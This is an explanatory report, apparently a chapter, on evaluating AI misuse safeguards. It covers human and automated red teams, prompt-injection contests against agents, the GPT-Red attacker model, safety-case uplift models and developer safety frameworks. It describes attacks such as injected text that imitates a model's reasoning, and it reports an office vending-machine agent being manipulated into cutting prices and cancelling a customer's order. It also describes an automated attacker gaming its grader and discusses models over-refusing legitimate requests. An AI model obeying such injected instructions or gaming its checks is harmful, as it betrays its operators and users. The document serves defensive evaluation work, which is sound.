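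Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. To test for this, Scale writes four requests on the same topic, each riskier than the last, and checks that the model becomes more cautious with each one. A model that refuses all four or answers all four is reacting to the topic rather than the risk. The model that refuses all four would still get a perfect score if it were measured only by attack success rate.

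In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts on six models. A language model marked an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44 per cent of prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16 per cent, and the best two below 1 per cent. Each prompt was a single message, so the figures don't cover gradual escalation. The violation rate also doesn't measure how many defenders the models would turn away.

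Oathout and colleagues use the gap between open and closed models to argue against over-refusal. They write that if a closed model won't explain how a port scanner works, a developer loses help, while an attacker moves to a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for common knowledge, which open models and textbooks already provide, but much less so for skills that only the strongest closed models have, such as finding unknown flaws in well-tested software, because attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

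## How human and automated red teams compare

Whether people or programs make better red teams depends on at least six things: how often a single attempt succeeds, how many different weaknesses the team finds, whether any of them are new, how much each one costs to find, whether someone could repeat the test on the next model, and whether the team can tell a harmful response from one that only looks harmful. A team can do well on some of these and badly on others.

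A red team's success rate depends heavily on how it is measured. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran in late 2025, in which 464 people used indirect prompt injection to attack agents running on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. They could try an attack several times before submitting it to be judged. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648. That is a success rate of 3.2 per cent of attempts or 12.8 per cent of submissions, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

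The prize pool was $40,000, or about $4.60 for each successful attack. That leaves out the cost of running the contest and the time of everyone who won nothing. A program's attempts can be so cheap that, even if it succeeds only once in 1,000 tries, it may still find weaknesses at a lower cost than a person who succeeds once in 20.

### Fixed, automated and human attacks on the same defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the automated method they thought most likely to work against each defence, and it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, but an automated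 search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The results can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the researchers used different attacks and tests on them.

An automated search can show how much a fixed attack misses. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, Nasr and colleagues compared one fixed attack template with a genetic search that could query the target up to 800 times. The table gives success rates for two of the four models they tested and some of the defences. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

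| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who used only that attack would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini was already safe, and could not have learned whether any of the defences helped. The search broke the undefended model in 75 per cent of cases, and half of its successes took no more than 58 queries.

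The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Competitors wrote instructions to inject, watched how the agent reasoned and acted, and then revised the instructions. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens the competitor had used, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200.

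The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. The search broke 69 per cent of them, and the fixed attack broke none. The human competitors as a group broke all 29, counting a scenario as broken if at least one person succeeded, and they generally needed fewer queries than the search.

The 100 per cent is the combined score of a crowd, though, while the search had only one run at each scenario. Adding people raises the chance of at least one success, just as repeated attempts do. Nasr and colleagues say that the search's results vary a lot between runs, so several independent runs would probably have raised its score.

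Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search broke more than the other two people did. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The study is therefore strong evidence that fixed attacks miss many weaknesses, and good evidence that a large group of motivated people finds some that a single run of an automated search does not. It is only weak evidence that a typical person beats a program. It also covers only one automated method and one kind of attack, the hijacking of agents, so it does not compare people with automated search at extracting dangerous knowledge from a chatbot.

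The contest's success rates per submission are hard to interpret. On GPT-5 Mini, 0.2 per cent of submissions succeeded both with and without prompt sandwiching. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent of people's submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7 per cent with spotlighting. This is probably because different people attacked the two versions, or the same people had learned from the first one, rather than because spotlighting made the model that much weaker.

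### People who write their own automation

Six months earlier, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. The researchers worked at Dreadnode, the security company that built Crucible, a free platform where people practise attacking AI systems. They analysed 400 days of activity on the platform, during which 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles, many of which involved getting a secret out of a chatbot. Only 1.97 per cent of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8 per cent of the puzzles they tried.

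Users solved 69.5 per cent of their puzzles when they used any automation, compared with 47.6 per cent when they worked only by hand. They used automation in only 347 cases (about 5 per cent), where a case is one user's work on one puzzle.

Crucible didn't record who was using a program, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to help sort the rest. This labelling makes the 22-point gap hard to interpret, since someone who sent five messages and lost interest would usually count as a failure of the manual approach. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Some of automation's apparent advantage must come from persistence, and some from expertise, since people who can write an attack program tend to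 know more about security.

Automation had the higher success rate on most puzzles, but on the puzzle that attracted the most users, people working by hand succeeded slightly more often (33 per cent against 27 per cent). Several puzzles had only one or two automated solutions.

Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues describe manual work as 5.2 times faster, but those medians give a ratio of nearly eight. The comparison is biased towards manual work because people don't write programs for puzzles they have just solved quickly by hand, so the automated attempts were made on harder puzzles.

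The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Mulla and colleagues scored individuals, while the 100 per cent in *The Attacker Moves Second* is the combined result of a crowd. Nasr and colleagues' search beat two out of three individuals, which fits the Crucible result. The kind of automation also differed. On Crucible, a person looked at the puzzle, chose an approach and wrote or adapted a script for it. The search in the other study ran on all 29 scenarios without anyone adjusting it for each one. So the 69.5 per cent is a success rate for people using programs, and is weak evidence of what a program would do alone.

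Automated attacks suit tasks that can be solved by trying many small variations, while people suit tasks that need a different way of asking, at least when the program can't generate the new approach itself. In one Crucible puzzle, the user had to get a value from a database table that the chatbot was protecting. An automated session tried 614 variations of a query, and the last one worked because it slightly misspelled the table's name. Few people would have continued that long by hand. In another puzzle, someone extracted a secret in 12 messages by presenting the request as a riddle.

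### From crowdworkers to attacker models

In the early studies, people were clearly better than automated red teams at inventing attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) collected about 38,000 attacks that crowdworkers had written against Anthropic's models. The workers were asked to "make the AI behave badly" (quoted in Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*). They received no worked examples and had to use their own judgement. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend.

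Two years later, Scale AI published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced red teamers got harmful answers to more than 70 per cent of a standard set of requests, from models whose defences had kept the success rates of automated attacks below 10 per cent. The study showed that those automated tests were inadequate, but not how much of the gap came from human skill, because the red teamers could hold a conversation while each automated attack had to fit into one message.

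Automated attackers can now hold conversations too, as Cisco's did in its tests of 15 closed models. They have also become more inventive. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which introduced Beutel and colleagues' work, that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. A year later, the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* often succeeded, but the researchers still noticed no completely new strategy.

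In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker that does find new strategies. The company trained it, a version of GPT-5.5, by having it attack a varied group of models while those models learned to resist. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios in a replica of Gray Swan's 2025 contest, while people succeeded in 13 per cent.

That reverses the 2025 result, but the two human figures are probably not comparable. In the technical paper, also called *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the measure as an average success rate. The 13 per cent therefore seems to be the success rate of the average human-written attack, while Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any competitor broke it. By that standard, the people in Gray Swan's contest would have scored higher than 13 per cent, though OpenAI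 gives no figure.

The paper also separates some of the reasons for GPT-Red's success. Ordinary GPT-5.5, without special training as an attacker, about matched the human average when it couldn't test its attacks on the target. It did considerably better when it could test and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. Much of the advantage over people may therefore come from fast, repeated access to the target. GPT-Red can see everything the target did in response to an attack, and in training it often also saw the probabilities of the target's words. A real attacker would rarely have that much information.

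GPT-Red's best-known discovery is an attack in which the planted text imitates the target's reasoning, so the target treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. Researchers outside OpenAI found the same weakness independently and described it in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Early versions of the attack worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the success rate fell below 10 per cent.

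The company also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because the attacker had incomplete information about the system, but it is a single case.

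Wallace and colleagues warn that their results don't show GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack it wouldn't try. It has also had less training on long conversations and on jailbreaks for harmful information, so its 84 per cent result is weak evidence about safeguards against, for example, biological misuse. OpenAI did the training, testing and reporting itself, and no outside team can currently run GPT-Red because the company keeps it internal.

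GPT-Red was very expensive to build, because training it took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. But OpenAI can run it against each new model at little extra cost, whereas a contest needs new prizes and participants each time. Developers can also store and replay human-written attacks at almost no cost, but these become less effective over time. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, none of them worked, while new attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same scenarios succeeded in just under 4 per cent of attempts.

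### Who takes part, and what they earn

The results of human red teaming depend on who takes part. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled competitors disproportionately influenced their results, so a model could look stronger in the same contest if a few of those people didn't take part. If a developer reports only that 500 people attacked its model, readers learn little about how many of them were skilled.

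Formal qualifications are a poor guide to skill at red teaming. The top performer in the original version of the Arena, Gray Swan's public contest platform, was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. When the Arena opened in September 2024, the targets were chatbots that anyone could talk to, and clever competitors could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Attacking an agent now means setting up a web page, a code repository or an inbox for it to read. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but only because the company works to keep them interested. Gray Swan supplies expert red teamers, so Fredrikson has a commercial interest in making them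 seem scarce, though harder targets plausibly do discourage amateurs.

Prizes have grown along with the difficulty. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Arena contest that paid competitors for getting agents to break their rules. The contest on indirect prompt injection has become a regular event, with one round in late 2025 and five more by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. In October 2026, Gray Swan began its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Reflection, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Competitors attacked agents in the same software that companies use to run them, which makes the results more relevant to deployed products.

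How organisers award prize money affects what people look for. Nasr and colleagues deducted points for an attack's length to encourage innovation, but a competitor can also earn points by trimming an attack that already works. If a contest pays for each success, people tend to concentrate on the weakest model. Gray Swan tried to limit this in its 2025 contest by giving every model a random false name and listing them in a different order for each person. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

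Public contests are also unsuitable for finding some weaknesses. They should not, for example, reward thousands of strangers for extracting a working method of making a pathogen. Gray Swan runs private contests for developers, with vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their safeguards. This keeps dangerous results from the public but reduces the number and variety of participants, which is the main advantage of public contests.

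### How instructions change the results

Red teamers also need to know what to look for, and the wording of their instructions can affect what they find. In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others did not specify what counted as a harmful answer. The time allowed for human exercises ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

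To measure the effect of wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite five sets of instructions, originally written for people, for different kinds of harm and at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. They gave each version to the same attacker, a small open model using PAIR, which wrote 100 attacks per version against each of five target models. After removing faulty responses, they had 20,812 results.

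Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they didn't. Success was less common when the instructions defined the harm, at 15.1 per cent compared with 18.7 per cent without a definition. Short and long instructions worked better than medium-length ones. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

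The results for examples and definitions are the weakest. Each of the five original documents either had them or didn't, so any other difference between the documents could have produced the same pattern. A lower success rate doesn't always mean worse instructions. Against one target, the success rate fell from 13.9 to 5.3 per cent when the instructions asked for a specific, very dangerous kind of physical harm instead of physical harm in general. The specific request was harder to get past the model's refusals, but a developer might learn more from it.

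No people took part in the experiment, so it can't show that human red teamers react to wording in the same way. A language model follows the text it receives, but a person may ignore it, ask the organiser what it means or copy a colleague. Still, the results give red teams a good reason to publish, or at least describe, their instructions alongside their success rates. If one team finds 20 weaknesses and another finds 10, the first may have received better examples.

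### Judging harm and reading harmful material

People have a clearer advantage in deciding what counts as a success, because automated attackers learn to exploit their graders. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to make a model produce a particular phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own message, which raised its score without showing any weakness in the defence. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand to remove cases like this. They also needed human judges in their contest, because the automatic scoring sometimes failed and competitors appealed.

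But people can disagree about what counts as harm. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use red-teaming datasets. The practitioners' professional backgrounds influenced whether they saw the work as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. The researchers argue that practitioners' ideas of risk tend to leave out who the user is, what kind of conversation it is and where the answer will be used. A program trained on such a dataset will repeat these omissions consistently, which can make its judgements look more objective than they are.

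Judging harm also means reading a lot of harmful material. Feffer and colleagues used programs to write, refine and grade their attacks, but they still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when reviewing the outputs. Automation spares people from writing such material more than from reading it. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares red teaming to content moderation, where companies have also tried to automate the removal of disturbing posts. It argues that automation should support red teamers and protect their well-being.

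An automatic grader can reduce how much human reviewers read by settling the clear cases. The reviewers then see mostly the ambiguous ones, which take longer and may be more distressing. Organisers who plan only for the number of items will underestimate the strain. Strain is harder to manage in contests, because competitors work from home, often without pay, and the organiser may never learn that someone is overwhelmed.

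### Combining people and programs

A common proposal is to have people think of attacks and programs try variations on them. Mulla and colleagues recommend this, but in their data, users who combined manual and automated sessions on the same puzzle solved it 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for those who used only automation. The mixed group may have faced harder puzzles, because people often turn to a program after failing by hand. The data can't separate that effect from the value of combining the two methods.

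The evidence better supports the claim that human knowledge makes a search more efficient. FAR.AI's expert and a random search chose combinations from the same list of techniques, and a far larger share of the expert's combinations became universal jailbreaks. Attacker models can use such knowledge too. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red follows high-level advice and examples of strategies, so a person who suspects a weakness can describe it and let the model write the attacks.

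Programs can also test whether the attacks people find work elsewhere. After the 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful human attacks on the other models and scenarios. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. A competitor who beats one model has no reason to try the same attack on the other 12, but a program can do so overnight. The developer then learns whether the weakness is limited to one product or shared across the industry.

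If a program tries the known attack techniques first, the developer can fix the weaknesses it finds before paying people to look for others. Otherwise, expert red teamers may spend much of their time rediscovering attacks that a program could have found for a few dollars. However, people who see the program's results may start to think of similar attacks. A developer can reduce this risk by withholding the results from some of them.

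With separate teams, testers can also estimate how many weaknesses both teams missed. Suppose people find 40 weaknesses and a program finds 50, with 20 on both lists. The program found half of the weaknesses that people found. If it also found half of all weaknesses, there are about 100 in total. Together the teams have found 70, so about 30 remain.

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the two teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be true here, especially if the program learned from attacks that people wrote. Both teams will tend to find the same easy weaknesses, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the estimate of 30 is better read as a minimum.

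## Turning red-team results into a release decision

A red team may report that it found 70 weaknesses, or that its best member needed three weeks to build a universal jailbreak. The developer can't tell from either result alone whether to release the model. The decision also depends on who might misuse the model, how much harm they could do and how long they would keep trying. In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a procedure for assembling this evidence. That May, it and several outside researchers published an example that ends in an estimate of risk.

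### The five steps of the UK principles

The AI Security Institute asks a developer to do five things:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, and against whom. If the usage policy forbids cyberattacks, for example, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
2. List the safeguards planned for the finished system. The procedure doesn't cover protection against theft of the model's weights.
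3. Gather evidence that these safeguards are sufficient. It can come from red teaming the whole system or its parts, from fixed sets of prompts and from automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or check what the developer collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that was strong enough at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute recommends sharing this justification with outside reviewers and sees value in publishing a redacted version.

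Writing the requirements first makes it harder for a developer to pick a standard that its results happen to meet, unless the requirements are vague. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions to help developers be specific. The AI Security Institute expected to revise the principles as the field advanced, but its list of research included no newer edition as of November 23, 2026.

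The fifth step is the hardest because the developer needs to know how strong the safeguards must be. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute splits this into choosing what to measure and determining which value corresponds to an acceptable risk. It proposes using the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which measures how much the safeguards delay an attacker.

### Measuring the effort that safeguards add

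Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that releasing the model with safeguards would add less expected harm than a chosen threshold.

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests. The set should cover every stage of the attacker's project, in the proportions a real attacker would need. If some requests are too dangerous to show a red team, the developer can substitute safer ones, but has to justify this, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards equally thoroughly to refuse both kinds. The people building the safeguards never see the requests, so they can't tune the system to pass the test.

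The red team then tries to extract the information. They can reword requests, split them up or start with the easiest. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Red teamers see their scores and can try again, with a limit such as one submission every five minutes to discourage guessing.

This produces a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of work. A curve that stays flat for 100 hours and then rises sharply suggests that the person found a universal jailbreak, while a steady slope suggests that each request needed a new attack. Two red teamers could have very different curves but end with the same attack success rate. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them to estimate how long attackers would need.

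Account bans need a separate test, because people who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system notifies red teamers when it would have banned them, and each ban adds a penalty to their recorded time. The penalty is the time a second red team takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes 10 hours, someone who worked for 50 hours and was banned three times would have a recorded time of 80 hours. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods, which the red team can't try.

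A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get answers to the entire set of requests before the developer's next daily patch. A real attacker would be slower because they would have other work to do between requests. In the example, the experts judge that a novice could use at most three answers a day, so the developer patches the safeguards during the test after every three answered requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

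### Turning effort into expected harm

An "uplift model" converts the extra time into harm. In simplified notation,

added harm = *a* × *D* × (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. *S*₁ is the average chance of success when the protected model is available, and *S*₀ is the chance when it isn't. Both are averages over the different amounts of time that people are willing to spend. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without AI uses the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

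The red team's results affect only *S*₁. Experts first use capability tests to estimate how an attacker's chance of success would grow over time with the unprotected model. The uplift model then delays that growth by the time the attacker spends evading safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day, which would take 20 days with the unprotected model. If the red team's curves show that getting 60 answers past the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker reaches the day-20 chance of success on day 60, and an attacker willing to spend only a month never reaches it.

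A simpler example shows how the result can guide a decision. All its numbers are invented. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack. Without AI, 1 per cent would succeed, and with an unprotected model, 5 per cent would. The safeguards make 80 people give up on the model and continue without it, while the other 20 get past them and receive its full help. The expected number of successes is

80 × 1% + 20 × 5% = 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8

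This compares with 5 for the unprotected model and 1 without AI. The safeguards have cut the added successes by 80 per cent, from 4 to 0.8. But if the developer had set its limit at 0.5 added successes, it couldn't release the model until its safeguards made at least 88 of the 100 people give up.

In their formula, unlike in the simple example, Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests they would make to an unprotected model, however long this takes. Followed literally, the formula can give someone who spends months on failed jailbreaks a lower chance of success than someone who never used AI. Real attackers could stop and work without the model, so a cautious developer should never estimate a lower chance of success with the protected model than without it.

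### Testing the premises

The safety case depends on several assumptions, and its result can change a lot if one of them is wrong. The table changes one assumption at a time in the invented example.

| Assumption | Successes with the protected model | Successes without it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people give up on the model | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 95 give up | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 60 give up | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
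| 80 give up, and the 20 who persist are the most skilled | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 80 give up, and a weaker model is available elsewhere | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The requests are representative only if the experts have thought of the routes that attackers would take. Clymer and colleagues accept that this is difficult when there are many routes, and they suggest testing a version of the harm that is especially easy or especially similar to legitimate work. If red teamers can't get help with that version, they probably can't get help with the rest. This is plausible for a filter that covers a whole subject, but a model's safeguards may work well against requests for one kind of malware and badly against requests for another. The developer therefore needs evidence that the version it tests is the easiest.

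The method suits harms that require an attacker to get many answers from the model over a long project. Clymer and colleagues say their case is difficult to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Some cyberattacks need few requests and move fast, since one working exploit may be enough and an attacker can use it the same day. A delay of several weeks offers more protection when the attacker also has months of laboratory work to do.

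Whether the red team is stronger than real attackers depends partly on its pay. The hypothetical developer hires contractors for their record of evading safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus for success. The contractors hold no shares in the company, because a shareholder would gain from a release and might not try as hard. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues. Red teamers can also use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a novice could.

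These conditions only make the average red teamer more capable than the average novice. After release, a novice can copy a jailbreak from the most skilled person who publishes one, and a small red team could easily have no one that skilled. Clymer and colleagues respond that testing has to continue after release and that the developer must be able to correct a dangerous deployment within a month.

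According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic has since tried to build a red team that could find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It declared the goal met in October 2026. Anthropic compared an automated system with the participants on the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Matching hundreds of people is a much better standard than beating an average novice, but eight questions cover little of a weapons project, and Anthropic designed the comparison itself.

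The people who keep trying may also be more skilled than those who give up. In the fourth row of the table, the 20 who persist would succeed 13 per cent of the time with the model and 3 per cent without AI. The other 80 would succeed 3 per cent of the time with the model and 0.5 per cent without AI. The averages for the whole group are still 5 and 1 per cent, but the safeguards now leave 2.0 added successes instead of 0.8. The uplift model accounts for the extra time that persistent people have, but not for any greater skill in using what they learn.

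People who give up on one model may turn to a weaker one that is easier to jailbreak. In the last row, that weaker model gives everyone a 2 per cent chance of success. The total with the protected model rises from 1.8 to 2.6, but the number this developer adds falls from 0.8 to 0.6, because the weaker model would have helped attackers anyway. Clymer and colleagues compare a world with the developer's assistant to one without it, and their formula has no separate term for switching. Experts can include other models in the baseline, but they would have to update it whenever a competitor releases a model. A developer should publish both the total and the number it adds, because every company could truthfully report a small addition while the total kept growing.

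Attackers' willingness to spend time is the weakest input. The estimate comes from surveying experts, who can't observe enough people planning mass-casualty attacks to know how quickly they give up. In the first three rows of the table, the number of added successes varies eightfold as the share who give up goes from 60 to 95 per cent. Developers can't check the answer against experience either, because successful attacks are too rare.

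Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that it is generally more useful than no model. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution at every step would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Their defence is reasonable if developers use the model to find out which assumptions matter most, but much less convincing as grounds for releasing an AI whose estimated risk falls just under the limit. In extreme cases, the developer may not need the model at all, because attackers gain nothing from using the AI if jailbreaking it takes longer than its answers would save.

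The safety case also assumes that the safeguards stay on. Anthropic reported a failure of this kind in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover these contractor chats for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and better known to the company, which limits the danger. But a red team attacking the public product could not have found the gap, so a developer also has to check where its safeguards are running.

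### What developers' own frameworks require

Many developers publish a safety framework explaining how they will decide whether a model is safe enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is among the most detailed. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

If a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a chemical or biological weapon, its developer should, under the policy, make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This will probably require a strong case that attackers can't reliably and sustainably get past the safeguards with jailbreaks. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, the argument should also cover well-funded teams.

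This standard resembles the claim in the safety case, since both concern how much risk the model adds. But Anthropic puts no number on "significantly" and doesn't require a model that estimates harm from a red team's hours. The standard is also a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic expects but doesn't guarantee to meet for the first group of models. Regardless of what its competitors do, it plans to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls, red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. A red team can test whether new classifiers are as strong as the old ones, but that comparison doesn't show whether the old ones were strong enough for a more capable model.

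Earlier versions of the policy made stricter written commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version listed the protections required at each capability level, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't provide them in time. The 2024 version required any system open to the general public to pass intensive red teaming. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It also found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models.

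The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each release. Each report has to describe the safeguards and how effective they are, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. This is a sensible precaution, because a company can use that argument to justify a release even when the total risk is high, as in the last row of the table.

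Outside review is mandatory only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and omits information an outside researcher would need. The trust can also request a review, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. The UK principles recommend outside involvement much more broadly.

The policy has no capability threshold for cyber misuse. Anthropic covers it in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, according to *Voluntary commitments*.

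Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards are needed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also writes reports on how well its safeguards work and uses them to inform the release decision. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general approach to misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Even if a red team measured precisely how many requests attackers could get fulfilled at each level of effort, no one could tell from the framework whether the result was good enough.

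Most other frameworks are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. It graded written commitments rather than safeguards, so a company with a low score could still have a well-protected model.

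Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For example, a framework could require that if novices using the unprotected model complete 30 per cent of a test project, no red teamer can get the protected model to fulfil more than five harmful requests in 200 hours. These numbers are invented, and a developer would have to justify its own with a risk model like Clymer and colleagues'. But with explicit numbers, outsiders could see whether the developer had met its standard or later weakened it.

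A company can also be more cautious than its framework requires. Anthropic's policy lets it pause in cases that its commitments don't cover. On November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But outsiders can't count on voluntary caution, and the law does little to make up for vague commitments. Although California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, Stelling and colleagues point out that it's unclear what would count as a violation. It's harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "sufficient" safeguards than a promise to meet a published number.

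## The argument for testing during development

Company safety frameworks concentrate on the decision to release a model. By then the developer has trained the model, stored its weights and often put it to work in its own research. Some researchers therefore want testing to start much earlier. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model can cause harm before release, through internal deployment or theft.
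2. Some repairs are cheap, or possible at all, only early in development.
3. A strong safeguard needs many rounds of attack and repair.
4. A problem that turns up just before launch has to compete with the pressure to ship.

Each premise is a separate reason to test during development, so the argument can still hold if one is false. But the premises support different kinds of testing. The risk of theft is a reason to measure a model's abilities early and guard its weights accordingly. The need to repair safeguards repeatedly is a reason to attack them while engineers are still building them.

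### Harm before release

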